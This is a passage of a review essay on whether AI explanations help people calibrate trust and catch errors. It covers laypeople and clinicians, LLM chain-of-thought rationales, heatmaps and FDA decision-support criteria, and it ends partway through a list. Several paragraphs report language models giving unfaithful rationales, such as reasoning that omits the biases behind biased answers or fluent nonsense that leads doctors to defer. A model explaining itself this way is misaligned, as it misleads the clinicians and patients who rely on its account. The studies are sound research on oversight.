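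These needs follow fairly directly from the errors, but meeting them may not lead people to make better decisions. In the RSNA article, Dratsch suggests showing radiologists the system's confidence, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, though his experiment tested none of these measures.

### Confidence or explanation?

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested how showing an AI's confidence and explaining its predictions each affected people's trust. People and the AI were about equally accurate at the task. When people could see the AI's confidence in each prediction, they trusted its high-confidence predictions more and its low-confidence ones less, even when they had to choose whether to let the AI decide without seeing its answer. Explanations of individual predictions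 had no noticeable effect on how well people's trust matched the AI's reliability.

However, better calibration wasn't enough to make people's decisions more accurate. Suppose the system is unsure about 30 patients and gets 15 of them right. A doctor with well-calibrated trust will decide those 30 cases herself, but if she also gets 15 right, her calibration hasn't improved the results. The system's confidence can help her choose which cases to check, but to do better than the system she needs information it doesn't have. If she warms the patients' hands, repeats the oxygen readings and gets 22 right, seven more patients get the right decision.

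Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether it helps to disclose a system's limits. In a preregistered study, 418 people from a representative British sample each viewed 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Everyone saw the lesion, a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the AI's training images. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, but made no diagnoses themselves. Those who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn a bonus.

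Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The limitation group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could substantially change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same.

Ventura and colleagues expected this disclosure to calibrate trust best, but their results only partly supported this. Calibration differed significantly between the limitation group and the group with no examples when the researchers judged it against some measures of the AI's performance, but not others. Surprisingly, people who had learned how fragile the AI was trusted its predictions more than those who had seen no examples (about 0.73 compared with 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1).

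The warning itself may not have caused the increase in trust. The limitation group had also seen two examples, and it did not trust the predictions significantly more than the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning. Perhaps any additional information about a system makes it seem more trustworthy. Raising trust improves calibration only among people who had trusted the system too little.

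The study found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but the statistical models that would have tested this directly could not produce reliable estimates. The participants were also never told the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The result therefore isn't evidence that such feedback fails to improve calibration.

The set of 15 cases that people happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust in the predictions and the AI's actual performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. People may have partly picked up on the quality of the predictions, as Ventura and colleagues infer from this, but the comparison exaggerates how much people did so. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same ratings. The set accounted for only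 about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

Ratings from laypeople are weak evidence about what professionals do when someone's future depends on the decision. Lee and colleagues studied real decisions in a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in 2022. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy, one from one year of past applications and the other from two. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

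Showing officers the higher of an applicant's two scores raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. If the officers had relied heavily on the score, the increase would have been much larger. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the university admitted so few people. Among applicants with two different scores, about 4.0% got in when the officers saw the lower score and about 4.4% when they saw the higher one. The data are compatible with a true effect of about one percentage point, which would raise such an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment also can't distinguish officers who ignored the score from officers who used it but sensibly disregarded small differences. Because an admission decision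 has no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the officers relied on the score appropriately.

The experiment also did not test whether showing uncertainty helps. The officers saw one score, with no sign that an equally good model might have given a different one. When an applicant got a 4 from one model and an 8 from the other, that difference was arguably the most useful thing the officers could have known about the score.

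Lee and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence about whether people can catch a system's mistakes. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. But De-Arteaga and others found that workers on a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow the displayed risk score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. The hotline workers presumably had other information about the family and could notice when the score didn't fit it.

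## When an explanation is taken as a sign of competence

An explanation can make people less likely to notice when a system is wrong, even though it is meant to help them notice. People may think a system's advice is good because it gives reasons, or because those reasons are long and fluent. They may also stop asking questions once they feel they understand.

This shortcut often works with human advisers. Suppose a doctor consults a colleague who is right about 70% of difficult patients. He explains himself clearly 90% of the time when he is right but only 30% of the time when he is wrong, because he hesitates when he is guessing. A clear explanation triples the odds that he is right, from 7:3 to 7:1, which is a probability of 87.5%. But if a language model is right 70% of the time and writes equally clear explanations when it is wrong, the chance that it is right is still 70% after the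 doctor reads a clear explanation.

### The feeling of understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Participants rated their understanding of things such as zips and bicycles, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain how these worked. The illusion is weaker for facts, procedures and stories. People find out at once whether they can name a country's capital, but they have more trouble telling when an explanation of a zip is complete. People also tend to think they know how a device works because they can name its parts.

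A list of attributions divides a prediction into parts. In the intensive-care example, low oxygen saturation added 26 percentage points to a unit average of 12%. With that oxygen reading alone, the system's output was 28%, not the 38% a doctor might expect from adding the two numbers. The 26 points are an average, which hides how much the effect of oxygen depends on blood pressure.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people using SHAP attributions. Participants played lenders on a website where people borrow from each other. A model used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk of a missed payment. After exploring a table of 16 loan requests, coloured to show the attributions, participants wrote down how they thought the model worked. They then tried to predict its output for other borrowers in eight questions,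 a test called forward simulation, and saw how they had done.

The researchers ran the study online with 107 people and over video calls with 40 others, each with a moderator. The table shows how participants rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7.

| When they gave the rating | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (not asked) |
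| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

People online got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average, and those with a moderator got 2.85. Guessing would have produced 1.86.

Writing an explanation significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only when a moderator was present, and those people also spent longer on the explanation. Most online participants seem to have realized how little they understood only after seeing their test results. A doctor alone on a night shift gets no such results, so she could explain an alarm to herself badly and still feel as sure as before.

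But the test required more knowledge than many participants had claimed. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the inputs, but six of the questions asked them to place the model's output in the correct fifth of the scale. The study also had no group that took the test without seeing explanations. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any, so the explanations may have caused only a small part of their overconfidence.

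The study also did not measure whether people stop inquiring once they feel they understand. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that people stop when a language model lays out reasons and consequences in a neat chain, because the matter already seems clear. This is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that counts how often people check.

### Reasons that contain no information

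People may trust an explanation even when it has no useful content. In 2019, Eiband and others compared genuine explanations with placebos that contained no useful information. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that people trusted the two about equally. A placebo for the doctor might read, "This patient is at high risk because the system's analysis of his data indicates a high risk."

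This finding is about trust, not reliance, so it doesn't show that a placebo explanation would lead people to follow wrong advice. Equal trust could also mean that the genuine explanations weren't much use.

The content of an explanation does sometimes matter. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. The model was the same, so people must have paid some attention to the content of the explanations. But they couldn't tell which explanations were true, so reading more carefully would not have helped them, though it would help someone given a placebo explanation.

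### Why ratings and predictions mislead

Researchers often evaluate explanations with proxy measures, such as asking people to rate an explanation or to predict the AI's output. These measures are easier to collect than the decisions they stand in for, but Buçinca and colleagues showed that both can be misleading. In their experiments on the fat content of meals, one group predicted a simulated AI's answers, while another made its own decisions with the AI's advice.

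| | Predicting the AI's answers | Making their own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Lists of ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Lists of ingredients (63%) |
| Right answers with similar meals when the AI erred | 40% | 63% |
| Right answers with lists when the AI erred | 41% | 48% |

A designer who ran only the prediction test would have found no difference in performance between the two explanations. One who asked the decision-makers which they preferred would have chosen the lists, even though people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. A designer who compared overall accuracy would also have missed the problem, because it was about 74% with similar meals and 73% with lists. The totals are this close because the AI was right three times out of four, and in those cases people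 got 78% of answers right with similar meals and 81% with lists.

People who saw the explanations got 74% of answers right, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's recommendations and 46% for people without AI. But they would have scored about the same by accepting every recommendation. The explanations also raised their trust in the AI from 3.17 to 3.56 on a five-point scale.

The researchers suggest that the lists may have made the AI seem more competent because they took more thought to follow. Comments from the 11 people who thought aloud fit the idea that people infer competence from an explanation. One reasoned that an AI able to recognise steak must know more than they did about its fat content. Another, who preferred the similar meals, took them as a sign that the AI "had data backing it up". Both inferences are understandable, but recognising steak is a different skill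 from estimating its fat content.

These results weaken the case for every explanation need that researchers have inferred from what users like or request. The clinicians who tried Wang and colleagues' dashboard asked for similar past patients and raw data, and designers told Liao and colleagues what their users ask. Such requests are good reasons to test a design, but the test has to measure decisions, including some where the AI is wrong. Similarly, Chromik and colleagues showed that people couldn't predict the model's output, a task called forward simulation, but did not establish that those people would have made bad loans.

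Some researchers still treat higher trust as success. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports average trust of 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones, and presents the increase as a benefit. But each participant used two AIs, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65% accurate, and greater trust in the less accurate one could easily do harm. The averages are also weak evidence because the study had only 15 participants spread over four conditions.

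### Rationales written by language models

A language model can give reasons for any answer, in whatever style the reader finds convincing. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to users, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the computation behind the answer. A written rationale can be highly plausible and still unfaithful, because the model generates it as more text and nothing ensures that the text matches that computation.

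The evidence that Afroogh and colleagues collect suggests that models often give flawed explanations. Turpin and others found in 2023 that models' step-by-step reasoning could leave out the social biases behind clearly biased answers. In a study of news verification by Gabriel and others, 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect rationales for correct labels. An incorrect rationale can still be faithful, since a model can reach the right label for a bad reason and report that reason accurately. Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, probably make fewer such mistakes, but a reader who has seen hundreds of good rationales is also less likely to examine the next one.

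Afroogh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reported slightly more favourable results for written explanations, but it also found no sign that they helped people distinguish good advice from bad.

Afroogh and colleagues also describe a study of the rationales GPT-4 wrote when recommending neuroradiology protocols. By their account, people took detailed, fluent rationales as a sign of competence and deferred to wrong recommendations. The model sometimes recommended non-standard protocols on nonsensical grounds, and it rarely signalled uncertainty. This summary is second-hand and gives no figures. It also describes an analysis of the rationales themselves, which can reveal nonsense but can't show that the rationales cause deference. Showing that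 would require comparing radiologists' decisions with and without them. The study is a reason to worry about fluent rationales in medicine, but we can't tell from it how large the effect is.

Designers have also begun to use language models to explain other explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studied models that put explanatory charts into words, and measured people's trust in the charts and how well they felt they understood them. It considers several reasons why people with less experience of explainable AI might benefit more, including that participants were overconfident about their understanding. Using a language model this way adds another source of error. The chart may misrepresent the prediction model, and the language model may then misread the chart, but the reader sees only the final paragraph.

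### The case for moving beyond explainable AI

Afroogh and colleagues conclude from results like these that the field needs replacing. Their position paper has nearly 50 authors, including Brian Lim, who helped develop Wang and colleagues' 2019 framework. They limit the critique to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a model too complex to read, and to explanations meant to give users the right amount of trust. They don't object to models that people can read directly, or to developers using attributions to find bugs.

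Their central argument is that an explanation of a complex model can't be both faithful and understandable, because a faithful one would be as complicated as the model and a simple one would give a false sense of understanding. They also present this as a logical paradox. Suppose a simpler model, *M*₂, explains a black box, *M*₁. If *M*₂ is completely faithful to *M*₁, then *M*₁ was never a black box and needed no explanation. If it isn't, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

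They add that the field rests on false assumptions, including that explanations calibrate trust. They quote earlier research that found people interpret explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of evaluating each one's content. In their view, expert review wouldn't help, because approving an unfaithful explanation only produces "expert-endorsed misinformation".

Some people want experts to test and certify what AI systems do, instead of requiring explanations. Users would rely on certified systems as patients rely on prescriptions. For example, doctors have used paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

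The paradox is the weakest part of the case because it treats incomplete and unfaithful explanations as the same thing. For example, a counterfactual explanation might be that a systolic pressure of 100 would have changed the output to "moderate risk". The hospital can test this by entering 100. If the output changes as described, the explanation is exactly true of the model, although it leaves out almost everything else about it. The hospital can also measure how often a simpler model differs from the original without building a third model. It could run both on 1,000 new patients and find, for instance, that they agree on 930.

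The experiments are stronger evidence, but only against particular displays. In the meals study, the simulated AI was equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, but people resisted far more of its mistakes with one kind than with the other. The critique also cites the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that transparency impairs error detection. In those experiments, a message about the unusual rooms removed any significant difference between the clear model and the black box. If explanations worked only as a signal of competence, changes like these wouldn't matter.

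People would still need explanations even if every existing way of displaying them failed. A doctor who knows that a system is certified as 90% accurate still doesn't know whether it works on patients who have just had surgery, or whether a cold hand has distorted tonight's reading. Paracetamol, too, comes with a leaflet on who shouldn't take it and how much is dangerous. Expert reviewers also can't confirm before a bail decision whether a particular defendant will miss court, so the judge still needs the base rate and a way to check the facts behind the score.

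Afroogh and colleagues accept much of this. They write of meeting users' "genuine needs for understanding, control, and reliability", and their alternatives include Miller's evaluative AI, which shows evidence for and against each option. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call an explanation. They are right that a hospital should validate a system before spending money to explain individual alarms. They also acknowledge that expert verification could be slow, reflect a profession's biases, and let powerful groups control who certifies what.

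### Checking an explanation

If people take explanations as evidence of competence, they need to know whether a given explanation is good evidence of it. The written rationale from the intensive-care example, "He is at high risk because his blood pressure and his oxygen saturation are both low," contains or implies several claims that require different checks.

| Claim | How to check it | Who could check it |
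|---|---|---|
| Both readings are low | Look at the record and repeat the readings | The doctor, at the bedside |
| The readings raised the system's output | Change them and run the system again | The hospital, on many past cases |
| Patients with such readings often go into shock | Count the outcomes of similar patients | Researchers or the hospital |

The doctor can quickly confirm that the readings are low, which may lead her to believe the rest of the explanation. But the readings would be just as low if the system had not used them. Afroogh and colleagues mention sepsis models that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of the disease. Suppose our system's risk estimate falls from 78% to 45% when the hospital removes a nurse's order for an urgent blood test from the input. The rationale is then unfaithful because it omits the nurse's suspicion, which accounted for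 much of the estimate. A doctor who treats the alarm and the nurse's concern as separate evidence would count much of the same evidence twice.

The erasure test, a common faithfulness check for text, deletes the words that an explanation highlights to see whether the model's performance drops. In a 2024 neuroradiology study by Talebi and others, attributions passed this test. A radiologist also reviewed them, and the researchers reported that the model had picked out relevant words. The words that most influenced its wrong protocol choices pointed to possible systematic errors.

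Afroogh and colleagues describe the same study less favourably. They write that the attributions often missed clinically important words and emphasised generic ones, and conclude that the attributions misrepresented the model's reasoning. But the model may have been relying on the wrong words, and the attributions may have exposed that fault. They concede elsewhere that it is hard to know whether the model, the explanation or the test was at fault. An erasure test can show that the highlighted words matter without showing that nothing else does. The hospital should therefore also change inputs that the explanation leaves out, as with the nurse's order, and publish how often the output changes.

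People also need to see the limits of an explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which users generalized from an explanation of one case to the whole system, or inferred more from a heatmap than it supported. It proposes conversational guidance to correct these misunderstandings. A simpler measure would be a note under the attributions: "These scores apply to this patient only. They do not show whether the readings are accurate."

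A warning about an AI's limits could itself be taken as a sign of competence. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, people who learned how fragile the AI was trusted it more than people who had seen no examples, although the warning may not have been the cause. A warning about a specific limit is probably safer than a general one because the doctor can act on it. If she is warned that an oxygen reading was taken from a cold hand, she can check it, but "AI can make mistakes" applies to every patient, and she would soon stop noticing it.

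The wording of a rationale also determines whether anyone can check it. "His condition shows a concerning pattern" is close to a placebo, since no reading in the chart could prove it wrong. A doctor can check "His systolic pressure fell from 118 to 88 in the last 40 minutes" against the trace. In court, a defence lawyer can dispute the date in "missed a hearing on 3 March" more easily than a general description of her client, such as "a history of unreliability". If a language model writes the rationale, designers could require each factual sentence to link to the entry that supports it and remove any sentence without such a link. This would have caught AICare's mention of digestive disease in a patient whose entry for it was zero, but only if the check compared the sentence with the entry rather than just confirming that the link existed.

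## Evidence from clinical decisions

Clinicians may use explanations better than the laypeople who took part in most of the experiments so far, because they know enough medicine to recognise a bad reason. To test whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice, researchers have to include some wrong advice and compare clinicians who see explanations with clinicians who see the same advice without them. Many studies don't do this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a study, an explanation could improve accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often.

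### Deliberately biased models

The strongest evidence is an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

The clinicians read about patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. From each patient's symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray, they judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI, averaging 73% accuracy, and then six with AI. A biased model made the predictions for three of these six (Inside Precision Medicine, *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data*). The explanations were images meant to show the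 model's logic.

Healthcare Dive reports how accuracy changed from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.0 |

Clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations still did much worse than clinicians with no AI. The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, not a significant improvement. They also added 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians tell good advice from bad.

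The experiment tested whether clinicians can tell from a marked image that a model relies on the wrong thing. They have to work out what the image means, recognise that the marked area is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and then discount the prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the clinician must understand both "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". A different kind of explanation might work better, but imaging software typically offers this kind.

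### Reasoning from a language model

A written explanation can at least give reasons in medical terms. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists wrote the diagnosis in their own words.

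A control group of 24 had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats. The plain answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis ranked five possibilities, with a short justification for each. The chain of thought explained step by step how the model reached a single diagnosis.

| | Plain answer | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
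|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 75% | 65% (first of the five) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Gave the model's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers separated cases with a correct explanation from cases with an incorrect one.)

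Radiologists who saw the model's chain of thought did significantly better than each of the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's mistakes. But the radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about as often with a chain of thought as with a plain answer. They seem to have done better mainly because they accepted right answers more often, and because the model gave more right answers when it reasoned step by step.

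The researchers also compared the groups on only the cases where the three formats were all correct or all incorrect. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with a chain of thought, 95.8% with a differential diagnosis and 89.6% with a plain answer, and chain of thought had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the model was right, accuracy was still higher with chain of thought. The dispute is hard to settle because the model got only four of the 20 cases wrong in its chains of thought, so the 23 radiologists made only 92 judgments about those cases.

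The differential diagnosis did worst, which is a problem for the view that doctors need to see alternatives. In three of the seven cases where the model's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, yet the radiologists usually gave the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. The ranking may also have mattered, since it puts one answer at the top, much as a recommendation would. The study did not test an unranked list with evidence for and against each diagnosis, which is what Miller proposes.

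Another problem is that some radiologists would have made the model's mistakes without its help. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure how often this happens among doctors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales. In the rest, it produced suggestions in the background that the doctor never saw.

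When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestions visible and 38.8% with them hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than two-thirds of the apparent overreliance would therefore have happened anyway. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included a correct diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. But every visible suggestion came with a rationale, so the study can't separate the effect of the rationales from that of the suggestions. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

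### Brain scans and heatmaps

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its prediction. Between October 2021 and February 2022, 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, judged whether brain tumours on up to 25 MRI scans were glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. For each scan, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction and answered again, then saw a heatmap explaining the prediction and answered a third time.

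The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap. Only the first increase was significant. The AI alone scored 88%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

The researchers recorded how each decision changed, which makes it possible to count the correct answers separately for right and wrong advice.

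| | Alone | With the prediction | With the heatmap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 correct | 612 correct | 616 correct |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 correct | 42 correct | 43 correct |

(These totals give slightly lower accuracy with AI than the averages above, because six doctors dropped out early and the averages count every doctor equally.)

The AI's prediction led doctors to correct 36 mistakes and abandon eight right answers. When the AI was wrong, the heatmap led them to reject the AI's answer three times and adopt it twice, so the heatmap did almost nothing to help them catch the AI's errors.

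Jin and colleagues think the heatmap failed because it marked regions without describing the clinical features in them or giving a reason. A bright patch over a tumour shows a neurosurgeon which region influenced the model, but she already knows where the tumour is. Unfaithfulness to the model was probably not the main problem, because they had compared 16 methods and chosen the one whose heatmaps best reflected how the model reached its decisions.

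The doctors also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely each heatmap matched their clinical judgment, but these ratings were no better a guide to whether the AI was right. The average rating was 6.65 in one case where the AI was wrong and 3.13 in another where it was right. The researchers chose these two cases as illustrations, which don't establish how often this happens.

Twenty-three of the 35 doctors asked for an explanation in fewer than 30% of cases, though they were more likely to ask when the AI disagreed with them. If heatmaps were shown only on request, doctors would therefore usually not see one when they had made the same mistake as the AI. In 39 of the 759 decisions, the doctor had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing any advice.

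The design may have made the heatmap look less useful than it is. Doctors had already answered twice when they saw it, and some may have been reluctant to change their answers again.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive-care unit

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice in conditions closer to treating a deteriorating patient than reading scans online. Nineteen intensive-care doctors worked in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The study used six sepsis scenarios, and the AI's advice in each could be safe or unsafe. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's doses and could change their own.

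Four explanations appeared with the advice: similar cases from the training data, the importance of each input, predicted mortality, and the value the system assigned to each treatment. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked.

The clinicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the additional looks were at the recommendation itself. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones. This was not a clear difference, but the study was too small to detect a moderate one.

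The doctors seem to have resisted some of the unsafe advice. Their final noradrenaline doses differed from the AI's by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when its advice was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. For fluids, the two differences were similar (155 and 171 millilitres an hour). These differences depend partly on how extreme the advice was, so they don't measure reliance precisely.

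All the doctors saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted the recommendations less without them. The gaze data suggest that the doctors mostly compared the recommended dose with what they already knew. A doctor who has just examined a patient and chosen a dose doesn't need a chart of input importance to see that a much larger dose is dangerous.

In the study, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each kind didn't correlate with how much they looked at it. They rated the similar cases only 1.4, although they looked at these more, relative to their size, than at the other explanations. Perhaps they found the similar cases hard to understand, or studied them closely but learned little.

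### Good advice with bad reasons

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight clinicians, four junior and four more senior. The clinicians recommended insulin doses for 40 hospital patients in three rounds at least a week apart: alone, with the AI's dose, and with the AI's dose and an explanation. The explanations gave scores for single inputs and for pairs of inputs that acted together.

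| | Alone | AI's dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the experts' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the dose alone. The rounds also came in a fixed order, so clinicians may have improved partly because they had seen the patients before.

For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations, without telling the clinicians, so that they made no medical sense. The benefit of AI help shrank and sometimes reversed, with the largest losses among junior clinicians. This is evidence that clinicians read the explanations, because nonsense would have helped just as much if they had treated an explanation only as a general sign of competence.

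It is less clear that the faulty explanations led to worse doses, because the researchers' measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. A clinician who kept a good dose but became less sure of it could score lower, even though it is sensible to lose confidence in a system that gives absurd reasons.

The good explanations may also hide faults in the dosing model. Three specialists reviewed early versions, and the researchers then constrained the method to agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's glucose had risen after his insulin was cut, and the original method found that this combination had lowered the recommended dose. The researchers considered this wrong, and with the constraint, the method reported that the combination had raised the dose. But the dosing model had not changed. If it did lower the dose for a bad reason, the original explanation was faithful and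 the corrected one would hide the fault.

### How good the studies are

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) is a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Ud Din and colleagues found the studies by searching five databases up to November 2025, and concluded that this kind of research "remains methodologically fragile". They excluded another 90 papers after reading them in full, because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations.

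The reviewers rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias, however good its design. They admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the reason for it is clear from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when radiologists saw heatmaps, but only three radiologists took part, and each had already read the same scans without heatmaps.

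Across the 51 studies, attributions improved clinicians' opinions of a system more often than their decisions. Ud Din and colleagues found somewhat better results for explanations based on examples or medical concepts in several studies that measured decisions. Designers could reasonably try these formats, but the studies used different tasks, systems and clinicians, so they don't allow a fair comparison between formats.

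The problem extends beyond imaging. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications and excluded 84 because they contained no study with users. Only 82 met all the review's conditions.

### Experience, time and access to the patient

Less experienced clinicians tend to gain more from AI advice and lose more when something is wrong with it. Junior clinicians in the insulin study improved most with good explanations and did worst with shuffled ones. The neurosurgeons in training improved more than their seniors, and inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often in the mammography experiment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 residents on written breast-imaging cases, and the odds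 of automation bias were about a tenth as high for those at the higher training level. The sample is small, so the true effect is probably weaker.

Spitzer and colleagues, however, found that chain of thought helped radiologists with more than 12 years' experience about as much as those with less. But the participants were practising radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine, so the important difference may be between people who can already do the task and people still learning it. A hospital that tests a system only on senior staff could therefore miss the harm it does to junior staff.

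There is much less evidence about time pressure. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* notes that a heavy mental load in urgent settings often makes overreliance worse, but it is citing other research. Spitzer and colleagues set no maximum time, and the doctors in the sepsis simulation took 5.4 minutes per patient. None of the studies described here compared hurried clinicians with unhurried ones. The clinicians in these studies were probably more careful than a doctor with five other patients can be.

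Most of these experiments also gave clinicians no access to the patient. Spitzer's radiologists had about 55 words of history and one or two scans. The clinicians who tried Wang and colleagues' dashboard kept asking for notes, examinations and original recordings, which an experiment like this could not provide. In the sepsis simulation, which did provide such sources, doctors blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, chart or monitor and 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output. People blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have been studying the original evidence harder than the AI's advice.

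The disappointing results come from experiments that used written cases, so clinicians couldn't repeat a measurement, such as a doubtful oxygen reading, as they could at the bedside. These experiments are a fair test of whether people can spot a bad prediction by inspecting its explanation, but they leave out the checks that an explanation might prompt at the bedside.

### What American regulators ask for

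When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software to regulate, it relies on whether a clinician can review the software's advice. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA's final guidance from January 2026, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. It replaces the 2022 version (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

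To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports health professionals' decisions or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

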